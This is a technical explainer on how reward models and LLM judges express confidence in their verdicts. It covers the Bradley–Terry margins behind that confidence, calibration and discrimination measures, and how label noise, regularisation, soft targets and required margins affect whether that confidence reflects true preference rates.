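# Whether the confidence of reward models and LLM judges reflects output quality

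## What a grader's confidence is and what it could measure

Reward models and LLM judges, both called "graders" here, are learned systems that grade the output of other AI systems, mostly text from large language models (LLMs). Developers use the grades to train new models, rank finished ones and sort good data from bad. People still do some of this grading, but they are slow and expensive, and modern training needs more grades than a team of annotators could supply.

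A grader's confidence is the probability it attaches to its verdict. Most grades include some sign of it, which may be a gap between two scores, the probability of the word that names the winner, or a percentage the model writes out. Confidence matters because people act on it. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes pipelines that accept high-confidence verdicts automatically, send low-confidence ones to a human reviewer, and filter training data by the same rule.

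### Reward models and LLM judges

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual way to train one. Annotators choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then add a small layer to a language model that turns its final internal state into a single number, and train the model until preferred responses tend to get the higher number. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the responses of another model, and the optimiser adjusts that model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Reward models are also used in a simpler method called best-of-N, in which a model generates N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

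An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade answers, with no special layer added. The prompt contains the question, two answers and a list of criteria, and the model writes a short explanation followed by "A", "B" or "tie". Developers can use an ordinary chat model or fine-tune one for the job. Several public benchmarks for chat models use these verdicts, and Lambert notes that many developers now also use judges to create preference data, which annotators used to produce. Some judges score each answer instead of naming a winner, and others choose a step on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

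### From scores to probabilities

A reward model's score means nothing by itself. What counts is the margin, the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model turns a margin into a probability. It assumes that every response has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, and the chance depends only on the margin m = r(A) − r(B):

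P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

This is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives 0.50, a margin of 1.1 gives 0.75, 2.2 gives 0.90, and 4.6 gives 0.99. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a response with a score of 7 could be excellent or dreadful. The margin is the log-odds of the preference, as Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) write it in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*.

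Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's chosen response. For a pair already in the right order, a wider margin always lowers this loss, so training keeps widening margins.

Converting a margin into a probability relies on an assumption about how people choose. A margin of 2.2 converts to a 90% probability that annotators prefer A, but only counting their choices can show whether they prefer it that often.

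### Four readings of a judge's confidence

With an LLM judge there is a choice of where to look.

**Token probability.** Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a score for every token that could come next. Tian and colleagues take the scores for "A" and "B", rescale them into two probabilities that sum to one, and use the larger as the confidence. This is the logistic formula again, with the gap between the two token scores in place of the margin. The method needs only one run, but many commercial models do not expose these scores. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) also found that the probability saturates above 0.999 when the judge writes its verdict in JSON, a rigid machine-readable format.

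A likely reason for such saturation is that a judge that reasons first has usually named the winner before it reaches the verdict token. The probability there would mostly measure how reliably the model copies its own conclusion. *CLSGen* (2026) similarly objects that token probabilities do not reflect the full reasoning process and change with how the software splits text into tokens. The probabilities are still useful, however. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that averaging all possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than taking the most probable grade in 92 of 120 cases. With averaging, judges that wrote no reasoning beat those that did in 30 of 40 cases, which is consistent with the copying explanation but does not prove it.

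**Share of repeated samples.** This method runs the judge several times with some randomness and counts how often each verdict appears. Tian and colleagues use ten runs, so nine votes for A make a confidence of 0.9. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calculates that estimating a probability to within ten points takes 97 runs in the worst case. The share also measures how stable the verdict is, not whether it is correct, so a judge with a consistent bias toward long answers can pick the wrong one in all ten runs.

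**Stated percentage.** The judge writes its confidence as a percentage next to its verdict. This works on any model and adds very little computation, but it is less clear how the model arrives at the number. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts two accounts, one in which the percentage is read off the token probabilities that produced the answer and one in which it reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Researchers have repeatedly found these percentages too high.

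An **internal probe** estimates a judge's confidence from its internal activations rather than its words. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) fit a linear model that uses the activations at the last token to predict whether the judge's verdict was right. They minimise the squared difference between prediction and outcome, and they don't change the judge. They report that the method needs about a tenth of the computation of repeated sampling.

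Unlike the other three readings, a probe must be trained on labelled verdicts, and it learns to predict whatever the labels record. Radharapu and colleagues took their labels from human votes between chatbot answers and from benchmark questions with a known correct answer. A probe trained on the votes predicts whether a verdict agrees with the voters, while one trained on the benchmark questions predicts whether it is correct.

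### What the number could be about

*ConfProBench* (2025) defines confidence in the standard way, as the estimated probability that a prediction matches the ground-truth label. That definition is enough for arithmetic, but when a grader compares two answers to an ordinary question, someone still has to decide what the ground truth is.

Suppose a user asks when and how the Great Fire of London began. Answer A is a vivid, well-organised account that wrongly dates the outbreak to 3 September 1666. Answer B is drier and has the right date, 2 September. Everything else in both is accurate. A grader prefers A with a confidence of 0.70. The figures below are invented but plausible.

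| What the 0.70 might indicate | The facts for this pair |
|---|---|
| What share of people would agree | 70 readers in 100 prefer A, since few of them check the date |
| How likely one annotator is to agree | The pair goes to a historian, who would choose A one time in twenty |
| How likely the verdict is to be correct | The task is to find the answer without factual errors, so the verdict is wrong |
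| How much better one output is | A strict marker gives B 8 out of 10 and A 7.5 |

The grader's confidence matches popular opinion exactly, but it is far from the correct estimate of the historian's choice or of correctness. It also can't measure size, because it is in the wrong units.

The chance that a randomly picked annotator chooses an answer is easy to confuse with the share of annotators who prefer it. The two would be equal if annotators never made mistakes. But annotators do make mistakes, and label noise means recorded preferences that differ from what the annotator, or most annotators, would choose on reflection. If annotators click the answer they don't prefer one time in ten, a 70% share appears in the data as 66% (0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30).

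Disagreement between people matters more than accidental clicks. Shen and colleagues cite human agreement rates of 73% and 76% from two well-known preference collections. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, the judge's preferred submission matched the human choice in 72.4% of 2,990 decisive annotations. The judge agreed with individual annotators more often than two annotators agreed with each other. The match rate rose with the judge's margin, so the margin carried some information about individual choices.

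Most preference datasets hold only one label per pair. Suppose a grader is 70% confident on each of 100 pairs, and the labels agree with it on 70 of them. It might be that 70% of people would back its verdict on each pair, in which case its confidence measures real disagreement. But it could also be that everyone would back its verdict on 70 pairs and reject it on the other 30, in which case the grader failed to spot 30 clear mistakes. Distinguishing these cases requires labels from several annotators per pair.

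Annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response, but Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. A pair rated 5 and 2 is then treated the same as a pair rated 5 and 4. For Llama 2, Meta added the rating gap to the loss, requiring a wider margin for pairs with a wider gap, but it dropped this term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Without the term, the margin can reflect only how consistently people choose one response over another. If two copies of an essay differed only in a misspelt title, nearly everyone would choose the correct copy, so the margin would be wide even though the difference in quality was trivial.

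### Calibration and discrimination

Having settled on a target, one can ask how well confidence predicts it. There are two separate ways to do well.

A grader is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that verdicts given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It is computed by grouping verdicts with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. The result depends somewhat on the width of the groups. Radharapu and colleagues point out this weakness and use ECE alongside a second measure.

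Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) brought many of these tools to deep learning in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older, smaller ones but much more overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for a five-layer network of an older design. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by raising its confidence in them. They corrected the overconfidence by dividing the network's raw scores by a single constant, the temperature, chosen on held-out examples. This reduced the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3% without changing any of its predictions.

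That is an example of recalibration, which means fitting a map from raw confidence to observed accuracy on labelled examples. Platt scaling is slightly more general. It multiplies the raw score by one constant and adds another before applying the logistic function. The map is less reliable on cases that differ from the examples used to fit it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier evidence that calibration and accuracy both get worse when the data shift.

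Even without recalibration, the same grader can be well calibrated on one set of pairs and poorly calibrated on another. Radharapu and colleagues found that one fine-tuned judge's stated percentages had an expected calibration error of 0.213 on questions with checkable answers, but 0.007 on RewardBench, an easier test. They attribute the lower error to judges being right more often on RewardBench, which brings their accuracy close to percentages that are too high on harder questions.

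Discrimination is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, regardless of its numerical scale. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Any recalibration map that always increases (a temperature, or Platt scaling with a positive multiplier) preserves that order, so it can change the ECE substantially without changing the AUROC. Conversely, a grader that attaches the same confidence to every verdict, equal to its overall accuracy, has an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help in deciding which verdicts to check.

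The literature uses these terms more loosely. Qi and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49 for the token probabilities of three judges from the Qwen3.5 family and call them "anti-calibrated". An AUROC below 0.5 means that errors tend to get higher confidence than correct verdicts. This is a failure of discrimination, and applying an increasing function to the confidence scores cannot fix it.

### A worked example

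Suppose a grader gives each of 100 pairs a margin of 4.6, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.99, and is right on 75 of them. All the verdicts have the same confidence, so they fall into one group and the ECE is 0.99 − 0.75 = 0.24.

ECE does not penalise uninformative confidence, and so researchers also use proper scoring rules, whose expected value is best when the grader reports the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. Here each right verdict costs −ln 0.99 = 0.01 and each wrong one costs −ln 0.01 = 4.6, so the average log loss is

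0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 4.6 ≈ 1.16

If the grader had reported 0.75 throughout, its average log loss would have been 0.56. At 0.50, it would have been 0.69. By reporting 0.99, a grader that is right three times in four therefore scores worse than one that expresses no opinion. The Brier score penalizes confident errors less severely, because the penalty for a single error is at most 1. It is 0.245 at 0.99, 0.188 at 0.75 and 0.25 at 0.50.

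All four graders are right on 75 pairs of 100. Dividing every margin by about 4.2 turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.75 and removes the calibration error completely, but it doesn't show which 25 verdicts are wrong. The confidences can only show that if they differ from pair to pair, as they do in the last two rows of the table.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on every pair | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
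| 0.75 on every pair | 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.96 on 50 pairs (48 right), 0.54 on 50 (27 right) | 0 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 0.999 on the same first 50, 0.90 on the other 50 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The grader in the bottom row has a worse log loss than the one that gives 0.75 to everything, but it is more useful to anyone who can recalibrate it. A few hundred labelled pairs would probably be enough to fit the recalibration map. Labels alone will not give the 0.75 grader the discrimination it lacks.

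### Why the order of the two responses matters

Calibration is easy to compute wrongly for reward models, in a way that makes them look better than they are. A preference dataset labels one response in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected. Shen and colleagues explain that the obvious measure of confidence, the probability the reward model gives to the chosen response winning, fails because it depends on that label. The model is right exactly when this probability is above 0.5, so every value above 0.5 counts as a correct prediction by construction and every value below it as a wrong one.

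On the 100 pairs above, this method puts 75 pairs at 0.99, all correct, and 25 pairs at 0.01, all incorrect. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.01 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.01, although the grader's true calibration error is 0.24.

The fix is to label the two responses "first" and "second" without regard to which one won, use the probability that the first one wins as the confidence, and count how often it does. Shen and colleagues enter every pair twice, once in each order. The example then has 100 entries at 0.99, of which the first response wins 75, and 100 entries at 0.01, of which it wins 25. The gap between confidence and win rate is 0.24 in both groups, which is the correct value. Taking the larger of the two probabilities as the confidence in the reward model's own pick gives the same overall ECE. Log loss doesn't need this fix because it is defined as the negative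 log of the probability given to the actual winner.

A reward model scores each response separately, so swapping two responses only changes the sign of the margin between their scores. An LLM judge reads both responses in one prompt, so it has to be run again after a swap. Its verdict can change because it can depend on which response comes first.

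## Why the pairwise loss widens margins, and what noise does to them

Whether a reward model's margins are too wide or too narrow depends mostly on how many labels bear on each pair and whether the model can memorise them.

### The loss and its gradient

For one labelled pair, let m be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. With σ for the logistic function, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(m), and the log loss is

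L(m) = −ln σ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m))

Its derivative is

dL/dm = −(1 − σ(m))

The pressure to widen a margin therefore equals one minus the predicted probability of the recorded winner. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.10 at 2.2, and 0.01 at 4.6. If the model scores the recorded loser higher, with a margin of −4.6, the pressure is 0.99. The pressure never reaches zero, so no finite margin minimises the loss on a single label.

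The pressure to widen the margin fades quickly. If each training step moved the margin by the size of the derivative, a pair starting at 0 would reach 2.2 in about 10 steps, 4.6 in about 100 and 6.9 in about 900. Each further 2.3 of margin multiplies the odds by ten and takes about ten times as many steps.

The final layer of a neural reward model multiplies a vector of weights by the model's internal state for each response. The margin can grow because the weights get larger, the two internal states move apart, or the difference between them lines up better with the weights. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the length of the weight vector stayed close to its starting value of 1, while the distance between the internal states of chosen and rejected responses grew throughout training. The distribution of these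 distances developed a long tail of large values. They compare this to the overconfidence of ordinary classifiers, since a reward model is a classifier with two classes.

### What unlimited data would give

With enough labels on the same pair, the loss does not favour overconfidence at all. Suppose a share p of annotators choose A over B, and let m now be A's score minus B's. The expected loss is

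−p ln σ(m) − (1 − p) ln σ(−m)

and its derivative is σ(m) − p. This is zero when σ(m) = p, which means

m = ln(p / (1 − p))

The expected pairwise loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the true preference rate. If 70% of votes favor A and 30% favor B, that margin is about 0.85, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.70 in A. At that point the votes for A push the margin up with a force of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the votes for B push it down with an equal force of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Log loss is a proper scoring rule because its expected value is lowest when the model's confidence matches the true rate. Some developers now use proper scoring rules as rewards when training LLM judges for the same reason.

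A reward model has to fit many pairs at once with one score per response, which works only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if they do, the fitted probabilities converge to the true preference rates as the dataset grows. If choices don't follow the model, training finds the scores whose probabilities are closest to the true rates, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and pairs that appear more often in the data count for more.

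The closest fit can still be poor. Suppose three annotators rank three responses in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each annotator is consistent, but two-to-one majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and a confidence of 0.50 on every pair, when the true rate is 0.67. More data can't remove this error. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes recent work that counts such cycles in pooled preferences as a separate source of error.

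In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues trained the same small network on choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model and on choices altered so that they didn't. After 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second.

The model is guaranteed to fit if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come independently from two separate sources. A developer can arrange this by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. The learned score is then the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response is a winner and how often it is a loser, so it describes the two generators and need not reflect anyone's opinion. The condition may fail when a developer makes the better response by editing the worse one, because the edited response depends on the original.

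Even a reward model that fits pairwise choices perfectly doesn't show who holds which preferences. If annotators fall into groups with different tastes, pairwise choices cannot identify those groups, according to a result cited in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). Identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

### Three labels per pair, or one

Real datasets are nowhere near unlimited. Suppose three annotators compare the 70/30 pair. There are four possible results:

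| Votes for A and B | How often | Best-fitting margin | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 34.3% | unbounded | 1 in A |
| 2 and 1 | 44.1% | 0.69 | 0.67 in A |
| 1 and 2 | 18.9% | −0.69 | 0.67 in B |
| 0 and 3 | 2.7% | unbounded | 1 in B |

The votes are unanimous 37% of the time, which makes the best-fitting margin infinite. This includes the 2.7% of cases in which the margin is infinite in the wrong direction. No possible split of the votes gives the correct margin of 0.85.

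Ten votes on a 70/30 pair would be unanimous only 2.8% of the time. Clearer preferences need more votes to reveal disagreement, because three votes on a 90/10 pair agree 73% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues similarly note that a true preference rate of 80% can easily look like 100% when there are only a few labels.

Even with a large dataset, fitted scores can be badly wrong if some responses are rarely compared. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) consider three responses with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, and the first with the third once. The 1,000 comparisons give an accurate margin for the first pair. In the single comparison, the first response wins with probability 0.73, but the best-fitting margin is infinite whichever response wins. If the first response loses, which has probability 0.27, the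 third gets the highest score, and a language model trained on these scores would learn to produce it. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-response problem of this kind in which the fitted scores have at least a 0.09 probability of doing arbitrarily badly on new comparisons.

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the labels for a pair never disagree. If a model were flexible enough to set every margin independently, the loss would drive all of them towards infinity. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of people prefer one response and 30% prefer the other. The model would then give the labelled response a probability near 1 in every pair, even though in about 30% of pairs that is the response fewer people prefer.

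### What keeps margins finite in practice

Real reward models can't set every margin independently, because the same weights score every response. Suppose a model can't distinguish between 100 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer, and annotators chose the longer answer in 70 of them. The model has to give the longer answer the same margin in every pair, and the loss is lowest when that margin is 0.85. The annotators' disagreement limits margins less as the model learns to distinguish the pairs by topic, wording or some accident of formatting, since each smaller group has fewer labels and is more likely to be unanimous.

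Stopping training early limits this effect. Zhu and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 work on training models to follow instructions, which found that a reward model's log loss on held-out data can get worse after one pass through the training set. During the first pass, every label is new to the model, so it can lower the loss only through patterns that carry over from other pairs. From the second pass on, it can also lower the loss by memorising individual labels. Stopping early also keeps margins smaller because they grow slowly. A pair that takes 900 steps to reach a margin of 6.9 will not reach it in 10.

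Regularisation adds a penalty for large scores or weights. If the penalty is 0.05m², where m is the margin, the best margin for a single label is about 1.6, which gives a confidence of 0.84. Beyond that point, widening the margin increases the penalty by more than it reduces the pairwise loss.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard the underfitting of reward models as useful. With one label per pair, the optimal rewards are infinite, and a reward model is usable because training never reaches them. They argue that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model, loses the protection of underfitting. In DPO, a response's implicit score is proportional to how much training has raised the logarithm of its probability.

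A reward model's confidence therefore depends partly on its training schedule. There is no reason to expect training to stop at the point where a model with 0.80 confidence is right 80% of the time. A developer who chooses the stopping point by accuracy may also miss it, because multiplying every margin by the same positive number leaves accuracy unchanged.

Hong and colleagues propose a different regulariser, which adds the square of the average score in each training batch to the loss to keep scores centred on zero. They present it as a way to restrain extreme scores, but it pushes every score in the batch by the same amount in the same direction, so it can affect the margin within a pair only indirectly. Scores of 10 and −10, for example, average to zero and add no penalty. They report that the model's internal states varied less in size, and that its rankings on unseen prompts and responses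 agreed better with a stronger reward model used as the ground truth. Rankings don't depend on the scale of the scores, so the better agreement is not evidence of better calibration.

### Noise that the model averages, and noise that it memorises

So far every label has recorded what the annotator preferred. Now suppose that a random share e of labels get flipped. If a share p of annotators prefer A, the share of labels that favour A becomes

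p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.3, the recorded rate is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. If the flips are random and the model can't memorise them, it learns this rate, and the best margin falls from 2.20 to 0.66.

| True preference rate | Best margin without flips | Recorded rate with 30% flips | Best margin with 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
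| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

No pair can get a margin above 0.85, the log-odds of 0.7, even if all annotators agree. A confidence of 0.66 can therefore be perfectly calibrated to the recorded labels but much too low for what annotators really prefer.

The flips preserve the order of the pairs because they multiply every rate's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, 1 − 2e, which is 0.4 in this example. Anyone who knew the flip rate could recover the true rate, as (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.9. But this only works if the flip rate is the same for every pair. If annotators make mistakes on 30% of technical questions and 5% of simple ones, a technical pair with a true rate of 0.90 gets a confidence of 0.66, while a simple pair with a true rate of 0.70 gets 0.68. The pair on which people agree more now has the lower confidence, and no recalibration of the margin alone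 can restore the correct order.

Label noise shrinks a model's confidence if the model averages over the flipped labels, but inflates it if the model memorises them. In a set of 1,000 different pairs, each with a true rate of 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.3, about 660 labels favour the more popular response and 340 favour the other. A model that averages over these labels gives the popular response a margin of 0.66 every time. A model that memorises them gives a wide margin on all 1,000 pairs, and about 340 of those margins point the wrong way. Real models presumably fall somewhere between the two, and researchers have deliberately flipped labels to find out where.

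One remedy is to change the loss so that random flips cancel out. A loss ℓ is called symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is a constant c, whatever the margin. An example is the probability that the model gives to the losing response, which replaces the logarithm of a probability with the probability itself. With flip rate e, the expected loss on a label is

(1 − e)ℓ(m) + eℓ(−m) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(m) + ec

As long as e is below 0.5, the flips only rescale the loss and add a constant, so they don't change the best margin. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that this approach also works when annotators err more often in one direction than the other. They prove that the learned rewards keep the correct ranking, which they find is enough to improve a language model.

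A symmetric loss is not enough for measuring confidence, because the same algebra applies to labeling mistakes and to real disagreement between annotators, and the loss discards both. With a loss like the one in the example, the best margin for a pair on its own is infinite whether 51% or 99% of people prefer A.

### Softer targets

Log loss widens margins because its target probability for the recorded winner is 1. Label smoothing lowers this target to 1 − ε for some small ε. With ε = 0.1, the loss on a single label is lowest at a margin of 2.20, the log-odds of 0.9, and rises beyond it.

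Smoothing by ε is mathematically the same as flipping a share ε of the labels at random and averaging over the flips. With ε = 0.1, it helps with memorised labels by lowering the model's confidence in them from close to 1 to 0.90, whether the label is right or wrong. But it hurts where the model was already averaging correctly, lowering its confidence on a 90/10 pair from 0.90 to 0.82, so no single ε suits both cases.

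Targets can also differ from pair to pair. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) sets each target to σ(γg), where g is the gap in quality between the two responses and γ is a constant. The gaps come from GPT-4's ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 or, in a dataset of answers from Reddit, from readers' votes. With γ = 0.5, a gap of 1 gives a target of 0.62 and a gap of 3 gives 0.82. The loss for each pair is lowest at a finite margin, γg.

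In their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, the softer targets raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how well models pick the better response, from 73.0% with DPO to 75.6%. The difference was more striking on the Reddit data, where ordinary DPO lowered the model's score on MT-bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates chat answers out of 10, from 6.84 to 6.49, while the softer targets raised it to 7.23. Kim and colleagues think noise in human preferences may explain this.

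They also report better calibration, which is plausible because the targets stop margins from growing without limit. But they tuned γ for accuracy, and γ determines whether a rating gap of 3 becomes a target of 0.82 or 0.95. The method also changes the meaning of the model's confidence. If the model fits these targets, its confidence reflects the size of the rating gap, and it tracks the share of people who prefer A only if that share rises with the gap.

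Zhu and colleagues take the soft targets from the reward model itself. In iterative data smoothing, each pass through the data updates the model and then moves the labels towards its predictions. When annotators have compared a pair 1,000 times, the model learns the true rate quickly and the labels settle around it. When they have compared a pair once, the label starts moving towards the model's prediction while that prediction is still close to 0.5, so the single comparison in the three-response example has little influence. Zhu and colleagues prove results of this kind for a simple table of scores, where the model learns the correct rates for well-covered pairs and is largely unaffected by the rest. Confidence should behave this way when evidence is thin, but it's less clear what counts as thin evidence for a large network, which may have learned a lot about a pair from similar ones.

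### Required margins

Some developers have instead trained reward models to produce wider margins. They usually subtract a required margin k from the actual margin m inside the loss, which becomes −ln σ(m − k). The pressure to widen the margin is then 0.5 at m = k, rather than at m = 0 as in ordinary training. Meta used a margin term of this kind for Llama 2 but has since dropped it.

Requiring a margin k makes confidence too high even with unlimited data. Suppose k is 1 for every pair. Each vote for A then adds −ln σ(m − 1) to the loss, and each vote for B adds −ln σ(−m − 1). For a 70/30 pair, the margin m that minimizes the loss is 1.43 instead of 0.85, which gives a confidence of σ(1.43) = 0.81. A 60/40 pair gets 0.68 and a 90/10 pair gets 0.96. With k = 3, even the 70/30 pair gets 0.96. Recalibration can correct this if k is constant. If k depends on how strongly annotators felt, the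 inflation varies between pairs, and its size is unknown for a new pair because k is unknown.

Kim and colleagues' loss starts to rise again once a pair's margin passes its soft target, but the loss with a required margin keeps falling, so a memorised label still has no finite best margin under it. A hinge loss, which Hong and colleagues used as a baseline, stops falling when the margin reaches a fixed value. But with unlimited data, that value is the best margin for any pair on which more than half of annotators agree, so the margin is the same whether 51% or 99% of them agree.

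Strength ratings are noisy, since one annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, replace them with a second kind of comparison. The annotator sees two labelled pairs and says which has the larger gap between winner and loser. The model's current margin on the pair with the smaller gap then becomes the required margin for the other pair. Because each margin sets a minimum for another, the margins can keep pushing each other up, and Chittepu and colleagues found that the loss could explode during training. They fixed this by capping the required margin and computing it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

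They tested the method with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models have scored every response, so they could check the results against the true gaps. When they chose pairs so that each preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, the model picked the right response most often, beating even a version trained with the true gaps as required margins. When they drew pairs at random, so that strong preferences appeared more often as the stronger one, accuracy was lower but the margins correlated better with the true gaps. The first model gained its extra accuracy on weak preferences, but random drawing was less affected by noise in those comparisons.

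*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model for role-playing dialogue without strength labels. The model can still generate text, so it can also assign a likelihood to each response, and the required margin is the likelihood of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If the chosen response is already more likely, the model has to separate the two further. If the rejected response is more likely, the required margin is negative and the label has less influence. This should reduce the damage from wrong labels, since the model will often assign a higher likelihood to the response they reject. But when the model is wrong, the labels that would correct it also have less influence. The paper reports a 13% improvement over ordinary Bradley–Terry training in ranking responses, but confidence produced this way partly reflects the likelihoods the model already assigned.

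### Priors and noise scales

A Bayesian reward model starts from an uninformative prior about each pair and moves away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents one that outputs a distribution over the preference rate. The distribution's mean serves as the usual confidence, and its concentration reflects the amount of evidence. The loss includes a KL penalty, with weight λ, for departing from a uniform distribution, in which every preference rate is equally likely.

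For a single label, they prove that the loss has exactly one minimum. With the uniform starting point, the mean at that minimum is

(1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ)

With λ = 1, this is 2/3, the same as adding one imaginary vote for each response to the one real vote. With λ = 0.5, the mean is 0.75, and with λ = 0.1 it is 0.92, as if the real vote counted ten times. The margin's limit is ln(1 + 1/λ), which is 0.69 for λ = 1 and 2.40 for λ = 0.1. The theorem assumes that the model can set its outputs freely for each pair, in which case ordinary training produces infinite margins. A wrong label still produces a wrong verdict, but the verdict does far less harm at a confidence of 2/3 than at 0.99.

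Their model also reads a number of labelled comparisons in its prompt before it scores a new pair, so that users can show it which preferences to apply. The researchers reversed some of these examples and checked whether the share of verdicts that followed the reversed preference matched the share of examples reversed. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two shares was 0.26 for ordinary Bradley–Terry training and 0.25 for the new loss without the KL penalty. Adding a fixed penalty reduced the gap to 0.14, and a penalty that weakens as the number of examples grows reduced it to 0.10. They call this gap a calibration error, but it isn't calculated from the probabilities that the model attaches to individual verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether those probabilities are accurate.

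A different difficulty remains even with perfect estimates of the preference rate. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that the amount of noise in people's choices varies with the prompt. The probability of preferring A becomes

σ((r(A) − r(B)) / q)

where q is the noise scale for that prompt. If the gap is 2 and the noise scale is 1, the probability is 0.88. If the gap is 4 and the noise scale is 2, it is also 0.88. Binary choices determine only the ratio, so a margin can't show whether one response is slightly better in a way that everyone notices or much better in a way that people judge erratically.

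Khorasani and colleagues use annotators' strength ratings to separate the two. They prove that a single comparison per prompt cannot identify q, and most prompts in their data have only one. They therefore train a small network to predict q from features of the prompt, which pools information across the dataset, and restrict q to between 0.5 and 2. Dividing by this scale softens the loss on prompts with a large q and sharpens it on the others. They caution that the fitted scale may reflect unclear prompts, hard tasks or model error as well as disagreement between annotators.

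The model trained with the best version of the method, which also adjusts for response length, beat ordinary DPO in 68.0% of comparisons on one set of 400 prompts and in 65.3% on another set of 800. A reward model judged the comparisons. These results measure the quality of the trained model's answers, and they don't establish that the fitted noise scale is right.

### The case for wider margins

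Developers have wanted wide margins despite all this because a reward model orders two responses correctly whenever the error in its margin is smaller than the true margin. If the typical error is 0.5, the model will almost always order a pair with a true margin of 2 correctly, but its ordering of a pair with a true margin of 0.2 is close to a coin toss. Pukdee and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on accuracy that rises with the share of pairs whose true margins are wide. They also cite recent findings that rewards with high variance are more effective for training language models.

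A simulation with 16 responses per prompt tested the effect of margins. In one condition, simulated annotators chose according to scores that were sometimes very close together. In the other, the scores kept their order but were evenly spaced, which made the smallest gap as wide as possible. Even spacing led to higher accuracy, especially when there were few comparisons, and the advantage was largest on the pairs that had been closest together.

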